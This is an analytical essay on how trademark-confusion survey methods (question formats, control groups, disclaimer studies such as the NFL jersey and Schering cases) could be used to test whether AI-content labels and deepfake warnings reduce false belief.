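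The Squirt and Eveready formats can give very different results for the same dispute. In a case about two books of moral tales, a Squirt survey found 36% confusion and an Eveready-style survey found 6.6%. The judge gave neither much weight. Another case involved socks sold at Sears and jeans sold at Gap, both called Workforce. A Squirt survey found that 35% of people thought the two products came from the same company. Hans Zeisel, a pioneer of survey research for trials, estimated the true figure at under 1%, because few people knew either name and shoppers were unlikely to see both.

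Squirt surveys can be appropriate, though. People recognise far more than they can recall, so an open question may miss confusion that would occur in a shop. The choice of format should depend on whether buyers are likely to see both products close together. Online shopping has made this more common, and Swann expects Squirt surveys to become appropriate more often.

Small differences in wording also matter in either format. One appeals court criticised the phrase "in any way" in questions about whether two companies are connected, because it encourages people to look for even a faint link. Most courts also reject questions about whether a company "had to" get permission, because that calls for a legal opinion. Asking whether it *did* get permission is better. Asking what a name "brings to mind" is too broad, since Pepsi brings Coke to mind for many people who know the two are rivals.

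### "Why" questions

*Why Ask Why?*, Charles Henn's article in the same issue of The Trademark Reporter as Swann's history, calls the follow-up question a "historical survey artifact" in its subtitle. The argument against asking "why" is that people often don't know why they gave an answer, and will invent a plausible reason if an interviewer asks. Shari Diamond, a leading authority on control groups in trademark surveys, thinks control groups have made "why" questions unnecessary, because the difference between the test and control groups shows what the disputed feature caused, whatever reasons people give.

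Swann agrees that the answers cannot prove what caused the confusion, but he still includes the question in surveys he commissions because some courts have rejected surveys without it and the answers sometimes help him interpret a result. When Facebook opposed the name Facemail, for instance, confused respondents mentioned the similarity of the two names, so they were probably not just guessing.

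In the Bad Spaniels survey, a "why" question also revealed a respondent's mistake about the law. The respondent was sure that the toy company had needed Jack Daniel's permission to copy its product. Justice Sonia Sotomayor quoted this answer in 2023 and warned that some answers to surveys about parodies might reflect the same mistake rather than confusion about the toy. Even if the mistake explained all 23 answers to the approval question, at least 39 of 211 people would still have named Jack Daniel's for another reason, and net confusion would still be about 18%. The objection is serious, but the mistake can't account for the whole result unless it also influenced answers to the other questions.

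### The Teflon format

*Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law* (Beebe, Germano et al., 2023) treats Teflon as the third leading survey format. It tests whether a word is still a brand name or has become the ordinary name of a product, as happened to "aspirin" in the United States. DuPont used it in 1975 to defend its trademark on Teflon. The interviewers explained that a brand name, such as Chevrolet, belongs to one company, while a common name, such as automobile, applies to products from many companies. They then read out eight words, including Teflon, and asked people which kind each was. About 68% called Teflon a brand name.

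Researchers using this format deliberately teach people the legal distinction between brand names and common names before testing them, which would ruin an Eveready survey. It is acceptable here because most people already know how they use the word "Teflon" but may not know the distinction. Their answers on the other seven words show whether they have understood it. If someone calls "refrigerator" a brand name, researchers can't learn much from her answer on Teflon.

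### An open question about AI content

Swann, Poret and the others write about products, so applying their formats to AI content is an analogy. It is a fairly close one, because experts have already used an Eveready survey on online news. The survey was for a dispute over thevoiceofamerica.com, a website unconnected with the US government's broadcaster Voice of America. Respondents saw either the site or a copy with a different name and said who they thought ran it. National Law Review's *Measuring Likelihood of Confusion* (2026) reports that a notable share of people connected the site with the broadcaster.

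A test of an AI label could similarly show each person one post. The AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon is a useful example. Half the respondents would see the post with a label and half without it. Both groups would then answer the same questions, one to a screen, with no way to go back:

1. "What, if anything, does this show happening?"
2. "If you told a friend about this post, what would you say?"
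3. "Do you think this event happened or did not happen, or don't you know?"
4. "What makes you think so?"
5. "How do you think someone made this picture?"
6. "Do you think someone did or did not use AI to make this picture, or don't you know?"

The first question asks people what they saw, before anyone raises the possibility of a fake. It can't measure belief by itself, because a person who writes "an explosion at the Pentagon" may only be describing the picture, like the people who said "Ever-Ready" because it was on the pack. The second question, like the one about the lamp company's other products, can reveal a belief without asking about it directly. People who believe in the explosion will probably tell the friend about it, while people who don't will probably say that a fake is going round.

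The third question is necessary because many people's answers to the second will be ambiguous. Its answer options are "happened," "did not happen" and "don't know," and researchers should reverse the order of the first two for half the respondents. The fourth helps separate viewers who relied on the label from those who had read a correction in the news. Questions about AI come last, so they can't affect the answers about the explosion.

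Researchers should write the coding rules before they see any answers, and it is worth coding the second question both strictly and generously:

| Answer to question 2 | Strict coding | Generous coding |
|---|---|---|
| "There's been an explosion at the Pentagon" | Believes it | Believes it |
| "Looks like something blew up in Washington, not sure" | Unclear | Believes it |
| "A photo of smoke next to a big building" | Unclear | Unclear |
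| "People are sharing a fake photo of the Pentagon" | Does not believe it | Does not believe it |

If the label reduces belief under both sets of coding rules, the result doesn't depend on a coder's judgement. Coders shouldn't know which group an answer came from, although they will sometimes be able to tell from an answer such as "it says it's AI".

Whether to hide the post before asking the questions depends on what the test is for. If the post stays on the screen, someone asked how the picture was made can search it for clues and find a label they would have scrolled past at home. Hiding the post is closer to how people use a social media feed, but leaving the text in view may be fairer for an article that readers study closely.

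Isaacson and Botner's finding has an equivalent for videos of people. If only a fifth of respondents recognise a politician, few will write that she gave the speech, with or without a label, so a low score would be weak evidence of the label's effect. Researchers can check this by asking a separate group of similar people whether they recognise her. Asking the main group beforehand would draw attention to her, and asking afterwards could count people who had only learned who she was from the video.

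### The trouble with "Is this AI-generated?"

"Is this AI-generated?" is a poor question to start with, though it is the most obvious one. A respondent may assume that the researcher has a reason for asking, and look at the picture again for strange fingers or garbled lettering. If the interviewer then asks whether the explosion happened, the respondent will be more suspicious than she was a minute earlier. The judge's objection to asking whether two advertisements came from the same company applies equally here.

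A control group doesn't solve this problem, because the question may affect the two groups differently. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a label cuts false belief from 30% to 8%, or by 22 points. If the question makes a third of the believers in the unlabelled group change their minds, but nobody in the labelled group, the rates become 20% and 8%, so the label seems to cut false belief by only 12 points. If the question instead mostly reminds people of a label they saw but ignored, the label will look more effective than it would be in ordinary use.

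Researchers can measure the effect of question order by asking the AI question first for a random half of each group and last for the other half. Any difference between the halves in belief about the explosion comes from question order or chance.

The experiments on AI labels described earlier are hard to compare because they asked about different things. Gallegos and colleagues asked who had written a message. Among people who saw no label, 31% said an AI and 39% said a human, so about 30% gave neither answer. If those people had been forced to choose and split evenly, the share who wrongly credited a human would have risen from 39% to about 54%. The 31% may also include people who hadn't thought about AI until they read the question.

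Wang and colleagues asked British readers how accurate an article about basic income was. A reader might give it a low mark because she thinks a particular fact is wrong, or because she thinks ChatGPT makes mistakes in general. Only the first reason is a belief about basic income. Asking readers which statements in the article are true would separate the two reasons.

The word "believable" is ambiguous in research on fake political videos. A viewer may find a clip hard to believe because the lips move strangely, or because she can't imagine the politician saying such a thing.

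### A feed as the line-up

People usually see AI content among other posts, so showing respondents a line-up can be more realistic than showing them a single picture. Zeisel's survey on cooking sprays is a good model. The maker of Pam had sued over a rival called Pan-Lite. Zeisel showed shoppers photographs of six groceries, including Pan-Lite but not Pam, then asked them to recall the brands they had seen. Of those who recalled a brand for the cooking spray, 45% said Pam. When he replaced Pan-Lite with another competitor, 7% said Pam.

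For AI content, respondents could scroll through eight posts, one of them the Pentagon picture. After the feed disappears, they would answer "Which posts do you remember, and what was each one about?" This question gives no hint that any post is false. It will miss people who saw the picture and forgot it, so a closed question should follow, modelled on those experts use for line-ups of brands: "Do you think all of these posts show things that happened, or that one or more show things that did not happen, or don't you know?" Respondents who choose the second answer would then say which posts they mean.

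The closed question raises the possibility of a fake, and people may respond by picking the post that looks least convincing, as witnesses do in police line-ups. Asking about each post separately makes people less likely to compare them. The posts also need to be similar in style. A single labelled post among seven plain ones would stand out, so the feed should include another labelled post, this one about something true, such as an AI illustration of a real concert announcement. Researchers can then see whether people reject the explosion in particular or every labelled post.

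### A sorting task

The Teflon format is better for measuring what people think a label means than whether it prevents deception. Interviewers could explain the difference between process labels and harm labels, then show several posts and ask which label, if either, belongs on each. The fake explosion could get both, but the AI illustration of the concert would need only a process label. People who put a harm label on the illustration are taking "made with AI" to mean "false", even after the explanation.

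That result would come from people who had just had the labels explained to them, which ordinary viewers don't get. To find out what viewers assume without an explanation, researchers can show a separate group the same posts and labels with none. The gap between the groups would show how much the explanation helps, and a large gap would be a reason to reword the label. Both groups should answer the questions about the Pentagon before doing the task, because the task would make it obvious what the survey is about.

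## Choosing the control group

Even a well-worded question draws some false answers. Many people agree with whatever statement a question contains. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, reports that this habit has inflated agreement by about 10% across a number of studies. Diamond's *Control Foundations* also lists guessing and beliefs people held before the survey as causes of false answers.

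Subtracting the control group's answers removes this noise only if the group sees the right thing. Opinion pollsters rarely face this problem because they measure how many people support a candidate, not what caused the support. *Limits and Considerations in Control Groups* (Simonson, 2008) traces the control group to experimental psychology and describes it as almost a requirement in trademark surveys.

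### Changing only the disputed feature

The usual rule is that the control should match the disputed product in everything except the disputed feature. Jacob Jacoby, who designed many surveys for trademark trials, explains in *Experimental Design and the Selection of Controls* (2002) how he applied this rule in a dispute about football shirts. The Baltimore Colts moved to Indianapolis in 1984 and kept the name "Colts". Ten years later, a new Canadian Football League team in Baltimore began selling shirts with the words "Baltimore Colts" or "Baltimore CFL Colts" and a horse's head, and the Indianapolis team sued.

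Nobody could stop the new team from using the word "Baltimore", the colour blue or a horse's head, so the only feature in dispute was the word "Colts". Jacoby's control shirts replaced it with "Horses" and kept everything else. The appeals judge, Richard Posner, disliked "Horses" and doubted that a name such as "Baltimore Leopards" would have confused as many people. Jacoby replies that this was a reason to avoid "Leopards". It would have looked bizarre next to a horse's head, and fewer people in the control group would have thought of the Colts. That would have raised net confusion and favoured the side paying for the survey.

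Jacoby calls a control strong if it shares many features with the disputed product. In a later case over unlicensed Green Bay Packers shirts, the weakest control he considered was a plain white dress shirt. Hardly anyone would connect it with the Packers, so subtracting its score would remove almost no noise. The strongest control he used had the Packers' green and yellow, the same helmet and the same large numerals, but "Ellison Bay" instead of "Green Bay". If the disputed shirt causes much more confusion than a control this similar, the result is hard to dismiss.

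### Controls that cause confusion themselves

A control can also be too similar to the product being tested. *Survey Says . . . Yes!*, by Harris and Eidem Heinze, gives the example of a rival that sells soda in a red can with a polar bear on it. If Coca-Cola claims rights only in the red background, the usual rule suggests a control can with the bear but without the red. But some shoppers associate polar bears with Coca-Cola. Suppose that 40% of people who see the red can name Coca-Cola, compared with 25% who see a blue can with the bear. Net confusion is then 15%. If only 5% would have named Coca-Cola after seeing a blue can with no bear, the bear caused 20 of the 25 points that the survey subtracted as noise.

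When Maker's Mark sued over a tequila bottle with a dripping wax seal like the one on its bourbon, the judge criticised the defendant's survey partly because its control bottle "could have been confusing also". In the snack company KIND's dispute with Clif Bar, KIND's survey drew the opposite criticism. Clif's expert objected that the control bar lacked a transparent wrapper, a feature Clif considered free for anyone to use. The court agreed that the survey might have underestimated noise, and gave little weight to its finding of 15% net confusion.

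Jacoby would ideally keep confusion in the control group below 10%, but that can be difficult. In his Packers survey, about 30% of people who saw the control, the Ellison Bay shirt, said that it made them think of the Packers, compared with more than 50% for the disputed shirt. The court subtracted the control figure and got about 20%. Jacoby, who was working for the Packers' side, objected that the Packers could also have sued over the Ellison Bay shirt if anyone had sold it. His objection is reasonable, though it suited his client. The 30% probably included both noise and real associations with the team, and a single control can't separate them.

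In a test of AI labels, an unlabelled control video can still contain clues to its origin. If it carries the visible logo of an AI video generator, or a comment underneath calls it fake, many people in the control group will realise that AI made it. The label will then seem less effective than it would if the video had no such clues.

### Counting everyone in the control group

A control group can't fix a survey whose questions suggest the answer. The US Federal Trade Commission accused Kraft of running advertisements that misled people about the calcium in its cheese slices. The Commission's expert showed some people the disputed advertisements and others Kraft advertisements that mentioned neither milk nor calcium. Everyone then answered a series of questions that ended with one about calcium, and saw the same advertisement again.

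In the control groups, 57 of the 91 people who reached the final question (63%) answered that Kraft's slices had more calcium than the slices in the comparison. In the test groups, 181 of 246 (74%) did. Jacoby, who testified for Kraft, concluded that the questions had planted the idea. They clearly did to some extent, since the control advertisements gave nobody a reason to mention calcium.

But the 11-point gap is misleading too. Only people who had given certain answers earlier reached the final question, so those who reached it in the test and control groups were no longer random samples of the same population. Dropping people after random assignment can change a result as much as choosing the wrong control. Of everyone originally assigned, 181 of 300 (60%) in the test groups gave the false answer, compared with 57 of 200 (28.5%) in the control groups, a gap of about 32 points.

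### The two controls a disclosure test needs

The trademark rule needs adapting for AI labels. A trademark survey usually has one disputed feature, but a labelled fake has two that matter, the label and the false claim. Removing each in turn gives two different controls, and a third version tests whether the label's wording matters. For the fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, the comparisons would be:

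| Test group | Control group | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fake picture with an AI label | The same picture without a label | What the label changes |
| Fake picture with an AI label | A post that doesn't show an explosion | How much influence the fake still has |
| Fake picture with an AI label | The same picture with a neutral notice | What the label's wording adds to the presence of a notice |

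In the earlier example of a fake video, 30% of people believed it without a label and 8% with one, which left open how many of the 8% were only guessing. Suppose that the video shows a politician giving a speech she never gave, and that 5% of a third group, who never see it, also believe she gave the speech. The remaining influence, meaning the difference between people who saw the labelled fake and people who never saw its false claim, is then 3 percentage points. The share of the fake's influence that the label prevented is:

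share prevented = (unlabelled − labelled) ÷ (unlabelled − control)

(30 − 8) ÷ (30 − 5) = 88%

If 8% of the third group had believed in the speech, the label would have prevented all of the fake's influence.

The formula is unreliable when the fake has little influence. If 12% of people believe an unlabelled fake, 11% believe a labelled one and 10% believe the claim without having seen either, the label prevented 50% of the fake's influence by this formula, but that influence was only 2 points. Reporting the three original figures next to the percentage makes this easy to notice.

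Many experiments use only an unlabelled version as the control. Wang and colleagues kept the text and layout of their article on basic income identical in the labelled and unlabelled versions, so it's clear what the label changed. A third group that read nothing about basic income would also have shown whether the article persuaded anyone.

An experiment with deepfakes of Tom Cruise shows why a control group that sees no fake is useful. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), Lewis, Vu and colleagues showed some British participants five videos, one of them a deepfake, and asked whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. About a third (32.9%) had, but so had 34.1% of another group, who saw only genuine videos. Without that second group, the first result would have looked like modest success at spotting the fake.

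Researchers can remove a false claim in several ways. Jacoby describes "no stimulus" controls, in which the control group sees nothing, and "purged" controls, in which researchers delete the disputed content without replacing it. Showing nothing is simple, but researchers may have to word some questions differently for that group. Deleting content works best when only a few words are in dispute. For the Pentagon post, a third option is to replace the picture with one of the building on an ordinary day and keep the same account name and layout.

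### A neutral notice

An AI label may lower belief because viewers learn that AI made the picture. But any official-looking notice may also distract people, cover part of the picture or suggest that the platform has concerns about the post. To separate these effects, researchers can show another group a notice of the same size, colour and position with unrelated wording, such as "Image description available". If this notice lowers belief as much as "AI-generated" does, viewers are reacting to the presence of a notice rather than its wording.

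It is easy to choose wording that isn't neutral. "Posted today", for example, could make an explosion seem more like breaking news. Testing the notice on a few genuine posts first would help reveal such problems.

The experiment on policy messages by Gallegos and colleagues has a control close to this one. The AI-label group read that the researchers had collected opinions from several expert AI models, and picked a number from 1 to 10 to choose which model's message to read. The no-label group went straight to the message. Any difference between these two groups could therefore come from the mention of AI, the word "expert" or making a choice. The group told that a human policy expert had written the message is better for measuring the effect of mentioning AI, because its label began in almost the same words. It isn't neutral, though, since crediting a human expert can also affect how persuasive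 a message is. In a dispute between two drug companies called Schering, Jacoby tested a "claimer", a disclaimer with the "not" removed.

### A fake confession

Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, psychologists at the University of Bristol, used both an unlabelled deepfake and a version without the false claim as controls in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They object that earlier studies compared people who had seen a deepfake with and without a warning, but had no baseline for judging how much influence remained. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses for all three experiments, which had 175, 275 and 223 participants.

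In the first two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video in which John Carter, a fictional local official, seemed to have been secretly filmed in a bar admitting that he had taken a bribe. The researchers made a genuine version with an actor, and a deepfake in which software swapped his face for another actor's. For the control, they covered the incriminating words in the genuine version with slot machine noise. Some participants first read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a generic one asking them to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". Both warnings briefly explained what deepfakes are.

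Afterwards, participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 labelled "impossible to say". They also explained their answers. The second experiment, in April 2023, had seven groups of 34 to 48 people:

| Video | Warning | Average guilt rating | Thought him guilty and cited the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, confession drowned out | None | −0.29 | 10.4% |
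| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake | Generic | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Genuine | None | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Genuine | Generic | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Genuine | Specific (false) | 1.29 | 65.8% |

Without a warning, the deepfake was as damaging as the genuine video. The specific warning lowered its average guilt rating by 1.52 points, and the full influence of the deepfake was 2.43 points:

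2.14 − 0.62 = 1.52

2.14 − (−0.29) = 2.43

1.52 ÷ 2.43 = 63%

The warning therefore prevented about 63% of the deepfake's influence and left about 37%, or 0.91 points. Using the percentages in the last column, it prevented about 52%. The two figures differ because a warning can make someone less certain of Carter's guilt without changing her mind. Because the groups were small, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining influence, calculated from the published test statistics, is roughly 0.2 to 1.6 points, so the warning may have prevented nearly all of the effect or only about a third of it.

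The choice of control affects this calculation. People who didn't hear the confession leaned slightly towards innocence, even though "impossible to say" (zero) is the sensible answer for someone with no evidence. If Clark and Lewandowsky had used zero as the baseline instead of the control group's −0.29, the share prevented would have come out at 71%.

The generic warning lowered guilt ratings almost as much as the specific warning did, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. But the generic warning had no detectable effect on whether people thought the video was a deepfake. It may have made them more cautious about videos in general, which would also explain why it lowered guilt ratings for the genuine confession. Much of the specific warning's effect may therefore have come from mentioning deepfakes at all, not from identifying this video as one. A group that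 saw a neutral notice would have helped to measure how much of the effect came from seeing any notice.

### Viewers who knew the video was fake

A separate analysis covered participants who had seen a warning and said that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, these were 52 of the 75 people who saw the specific warning and the deepfake. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group, and 28 of the 52 (53.8%) relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the second experiment, 47 people who had read either warning rated the video as fake. Their average guilt rating was 0.43, compared with −0.29 in the control group.

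This is the most surprising finding, but the comparison behind it has the same weakness as the one in the Kraft case. People who decide a video is fake are not a random sample of its viewers. They may be more sceptical than average, in which case the comparison probably understates how much a fake can influence someone who knows what it is. Many were also not relying on the warning. In the second experiment, 28 of the 34 people who saw the deepfake with the specific warning thought it was fake, but only 12 of those 28 mentioned the warning as a reason, while 20 mentioned something in the video, such as a visual defect.

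The way the researchers excluded participants could also make the warnings look less effective than they were. In the groups that heard the confession, they excluded anyone who couldn't remember where Carter said the money was hidden, which he revealed in the closing seconds. A participant who read the warning and stopped paying attention would fail this check, even though the warning had worked. In the second experiment, 49 of the original 338 people failed an attention check. The group with the deepfake and the specific warning ended up the smallest, though that may be due to chance.

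Clark and Lewandowsky emphasise a different caveat. Carter was a fictional character, so participants had to judge a fake video inside an invented story. Some may have treated the confession as part of the plot, just as few people watching a crime film decide that a character is innocent because the film is fiction. The researchers say that the participants' written explanations gave no sign of this, but they can't rule it out. The absence of such comments is only weak reassurance, because a person might treat the confession as part of the plot without saying so.

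The other two experiments each lacked a necessary control. The first had no group that saw the deepfake without a warning, so it can show that the deepfake still influenced people who were warned (0.87 compared with −0.40) but not how much influence the warning prevented. It also showed that the influence could spread to a related judgement, since people who had seen the labelled deepfake were more inclined than the control group to think Carter unsuitable for public office.

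It also revealed a drawback of the drowned-out control. When the researchers asked whether the video showed what had actually happened, some people in the control group answered that most of it had been bleeped out. Others thought the question was whether Carter's account was accurate. The researchers decided the answers were not meaningful.

The third experiment, in September 2024, used a less serious offence. British participants watched Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, appear to confess that she had been seen eating a burger. The deepfake came from a generative AI tool trained on a three-minute video of an actor. Of those who saw it without a warning, 87.5% believed the confession and cited the video, compared with 56% of those who had read the specific warning. The experiment had no control video, so nobody knows how many participants would have believed that Palmer ate a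 burger without hearing her confess. Still, a similar pattern with a different story and technology makes it less likely that the results depended on a peculiarity of the Carter video.

### A larger follow-up

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 British adults in groups of about 250. Participants read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run accident, in which a local politician, Christian Whittaker, complained about dangerous roads. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast who claimed she had seen Whittaker driving the car. The control group read the briefing but saw no video, which made it a "no stimulus" control. All groups answered the same questions about Whittaker's guilt, but only people who had seen a video were asked about it.

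Half of the viewers saw a warning for at least five seconds before the video. The warning was worded more cautiously than in the earlier study. It stated that someone had flagged the video as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". The researchers kept every participant in the analysis, which avoided excluding people who had stopped listening because of the warning.

In both experiments, the warning lowered guilt ratings, but people who had read it still thought Whittaker guiltier than the control group did. The samples were large enough that this remaining influence is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the first experiment, the researchers also varied the woman's accent, expecting British participants to trust an Indian accent less than a British one. Instead, the Indian-accented deepfake led to higher guilt ratings, and fewer people recognised it as fake. This may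 be because people notice flaws in an artificial voice more easily when they know the accent well.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The fraudster description lowered guilt ratings more than the deepfake warning did. Even together, the two removed only about half of the influence that the "doctor" video had without a warning. A rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that the warning alone removed about a third.

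This is much less than the 63% in the Carter experiment. The more cautious warning may be part of the reason, as may the small groups in the earlier study, whose margin of error extends to about a third. The kind of claim also differed. A man's confession is little evidence once we know he never made it, but someone reading about Whittaker might suspect that a real witness had made the same accusation elsewhere. The two studies also used different controls, which may explain part of the gap. Each figure is the share prevented for a particular fake, warning and control, so neither measures the effectiveness of deepfake labels in general.

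A claim can keep influencing people after they learn it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that this happens because the warning leaves people without a culprit for the accident. Since an unexplained crash is uncomfortable to think about, they may go back to the only explanation they have. If this is right, a warning should work better when it comes with a different account of what happened. An experiment could test this by adding a group that reads the warning and then learns that the police have charged another driver.

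## What tests of trademark disclaimers have found

Trademark disclaimers, which deny a connection between a product and another company, are the closest precedent for AI labels. In both cases, a company leaves something potentially misleading in place and adds words meant to correct it. Trademark lawyers were arguing about whether such notices can undo a false belief long before deepfakes existed.

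### Who has to prove that a disclaimer works

In 1983 *Consumer Reports* praised a lightweight vacuum cleaner, the Regina Powerteam, and Regina quoted the review in television commercials. The magazine's publisher, Consumers Union, which accepts no advertising, sued because it feared viewers would think it had endorsed the vacuum. The commercials already stated on screen that the magazine was not affiliated with Regina and did not endorse products. Consumers Union objected that viewers might think the magazine had made an exception for the Powerteam, so Regina then reworded the notice. In one commercial the notice stayed on screen for 14 of 29.5 seconds.

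In *Consumers Union of United States, Inc. v. General Signal Corp* (1984), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, explained its November 1983 decision to lift a trial judge's ban on commercials that carried a disclaimer. The judges called disclaimers "a favored way of alleviating consumer confusion" and held that courts should prefer one to a ban whenever it has a reasonable chance of working. They had no evidence on whether viewers read the disclaimer. The only evidence of confusion was a statement from Consumers Union's own director, so the judges went by the disclaimer's wording and its time on screen.

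Other Second Circuit judges were much stricter in *Home Box Office, Inc. v. Showtime/the Movie Channel Inc* (1987). The television service Showtime had launched the slogan "SHOWTIME & HBO. It's Not Either/Or Anymore." Showtime said it was encouraging viewers to subscribe to both. Its rival HBO presented a consumer study from four cities and persuaded the court that the slogan could make people think the two had merged or were advertising together. The trial judge had allowed the slogan if a prominent disclaimer went with it. The appeals court withdrew that permission, noting that one Showtime brochure had the slogan on the back and the disclaimer on an inside panel. To use a disclaimer in future, Showtime would face "a heavy burden" to present evidence that the disclaimer would significantly reduce confusion.

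The judges reasoned that HBO had already proved the slogan confusing, and that Showtime had no right to use HBO's name until it showed that it had fixed the confusion. Otherwise HBO would have to prove its case again every time Showtime changed the notice. On the same day, the court approved a disclaimer in another case, where the trial judge had found only minimal to moderate confusion.

Courts elsewhere adopted the rule, and the Second Circuit was still enforcing it in 2005. McDermott Will & Emery's *Effective Disclaimer Required to Avoid Likelihood of Confusion* (2005) describes a dispute over frozen meals whose packets displayed "Points", a Weight Watchers trademark, with an asterisk leading to a disclaimer on the back. The trial judge had asked only for larger print, but the appeals court sent the case back because the manufacturer had not proved that the disclaimer worked.

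The EU's AI Act is closer to the 1983 approach, because companies that disclose a deep fake don't have to show that the disclosure corrects anyone's false belief. A rule modelled on the Showtime case would require that evidence. The judges' worry about starting again with every new notice applies even more strongly to social media platforms, which can redesign a label overnight.

### The football jerseys

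Much of the scepticism about disclaimers comes from one survey. Wichita Falls Sportswear sold replica football jerseys without a licence from the National Football League, and a judge ordered it to label them "Not authorized or sponsored by the NFL". The company put some disclaimers on the backs of labels and others well below the collar, where shoppers wouldn't see them. In *Nat. Football League v. Wichita Falls Sportswear* (1982), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington banned the jerseys altogether. It left open whether a disclaimer could be enough for a more honest seller.

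Jacob Jacoby had run a survey for the case, and he and Robert Raskopf published its results on disclaimers in 1986. Beebe, Germano and Steckel (2026), in *Can Disclaimers of Affiliation Dispel Trademark Confusion?*, call their article the most influential empirical work on the subject. Interviewers visited 1,471 people at home and showed them jerseys with or without a disclaimer sewn into the neckline, in larger print than almost anything else on the label. They asked whether the manufacturer "[had] to get authorization or sponsorship, that is, permission, to make it". Of those who saw no disclaimer, 58% said yes, compared with 59.1% of those who saw one. Jacoby and Raskopf concluded that the disclaimer had almost no effect on confusion, and the judges in the Showtime case cited them.

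Raskopf was one of the football league's lawyers in the lawsuit, and his side benefited from the finding that disclaimers don't work. A bigger problem is that respondents were asked whether the company had to get permission, wording that most courts now reject. Someone could believe the disclaimer and still answer yes.

The court's figures suggest that the question measured what people assume about football shirts in general. Among those who saw officially licensed jerseys with a player's name, 55.5% thought the manufacturer needed permission, compared with 53.6% of those who saw Wichita's version. For jerseys with a city's name, the shares were 45.3% and 41.8%.

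The survey also counted how many people associated the jerseys with the NFL. More than half did so for every unauthorised jersey, even with the disclaimer. But a disclaimer that names the NFL brings the league to mind, so this measure could not show whether anyone had understood the disclaimer. The survey is therefore weak evidence that disclaimers fail, although American courts have relied on it for decades.

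### The footnote in the drug brochure

Jacoby's next study had a better design. Two unrelated drug companies were called Schering because the United States had seized the German company's American business during the Second World War and later sold it. In *Schering Corp. v. Schering Aktiengesellschaft* (1987), the US District Court for the District of New Jersey listed doctors, pharmacists and nurses among those who had actually confused the two. The lawsuit began after Berlex, an American subsidiary of the German company, named its parent in promotional material.

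In a study published with George Szybillo in 1994, Jacoby showed 300 physicians and 300 pharmacists a twelve-page Berlex brochure. A third of each group saw a footnote on page three stating that the German company was not connected with the American one. Another third saw no footnote, and the last third saw the "claimer", the same footnote without the word "not". The questions included who put out the products and whether any other company was involved.

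Beebe and colleagues found no significant difference in answers between the three versions. Jacoby and Szybillo concluded that disclaimers relying on short words such as "no" and "not" are unlikely to work. But if readers had seen the footnote and overlooked only the "not", both footnotes would have made more people believe in a connection than the brochure without one. The similar answers would be expected if hardly anyone had seen the footnote, and Beebe and colleagues also think that most readers never noticed it.

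However, *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) reports that the disclaimer reduced wrong answers from 58% to 46%. With 200 people in each group, a difference that large would normally be statistically significant. The two summaries may refer to different questions, since the survey asked several. The paper also reports that fewer people believed in a connection after reading the claimer than after reading the disclaimer, which is hard to explain if readers understood either statement.

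Researchers could easily test AI labels with the claimer used in trademark studies, a notice that says the opposite of the disclaimer. For the fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, one group would see "AI-generated" and another would see a false notice in the same place and style, such as "Not AI-generated". If both groups are equally likely to say that AI made the picture, the label isn't affecting what people believe. The researchers would have to tell the second group the truth afterwards.

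### A disclaimer that may have backfired

An accurate disclaimer can also lead people to a worse decision. Florida required dentists who advertised credentials from the American Academy of Implant Dentistry to add that the state's dental board did not recognise implant dentistry as a specialty, or the academy as a "bona fide specialty accrediting organization". Green and Armstrong tested the notice for a court case. In November 2007, interviewers in three Florida shopping malls asked 317 people to choose between two advertised dentists for a friend who needed an implant. One listed the academy's credentials and the other listed none.

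Without a disclaimer, 13% of participants recommended the less qualified dentist, compared with 21% of those who saw the required disclaimer. In a third group, which saw a version that Green and Armstrong had rewritten to describe the academy's training, 15% did.

Those results are uncertain. With 112 people in the group without a disclaimer and 100 in the group with the required one, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point difference runs from about −2 to +18 points. The difference was much larger among women (13% and 28%) than among men (14% and 15%), but those groups were even smaller. Green and Armstrong, who oppose mandatory disclaimers in principle, write that such notices increased confusion in all 18 studies they reviewed, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures for the Schering brochure.

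Half the participants kept the advertisements while they answered questions about them. Among those who saw the required disclaimer, 57% of participants who kept the advertisement agreed that the academy was "not a bona fide credentialing organization", compared with 39% of those who had handed it back. Green and Armstrong counted agreement as a mistake and concluded that longer exposure caused more confusion. But the statement is very similar to the disclaimer's wording, so some of these people were probably just repeating what they had read. They had noticed the disclaimer but drew the wrong inference from it, and a larger font would only have made that worse.

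### The new Bad Spaniels tag

Jack Daniel's won its first trial over the Bad Spaniels dog toy largely because of a 2015 survey. The toy's manufacturer then printed a much blunter disclaimer on the back of the hang tag. It described the toy as a parody, denied any affiliation with Jack Daniel's, told shoppers not to be confused and gave the correct answers to the survey's questions. In July 2023 Keyes showed the new tag to a new group of 211 likely buyers of dog toys and asked them the same questions.

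| | 2015, small disclaimer | 2023, blunt disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Named Jack Daniel's at least once | 62 (29.4%) | 67 (31.7%) |
| In answer to the approval question | 23 (10.9%) | 5 (2.4%) |
| In answer to the affiliation question | 4 (1.9%) | 21 (10.0%) |

The percentages are shares of all 211 respondents in each survey. Keyes infers that the new tag convinced people the toy company didn't need permission, but left more of them thinking the two companies must be connected in some way. If the surveys had asked only about approval, the disclaimer would have seemed very effective.

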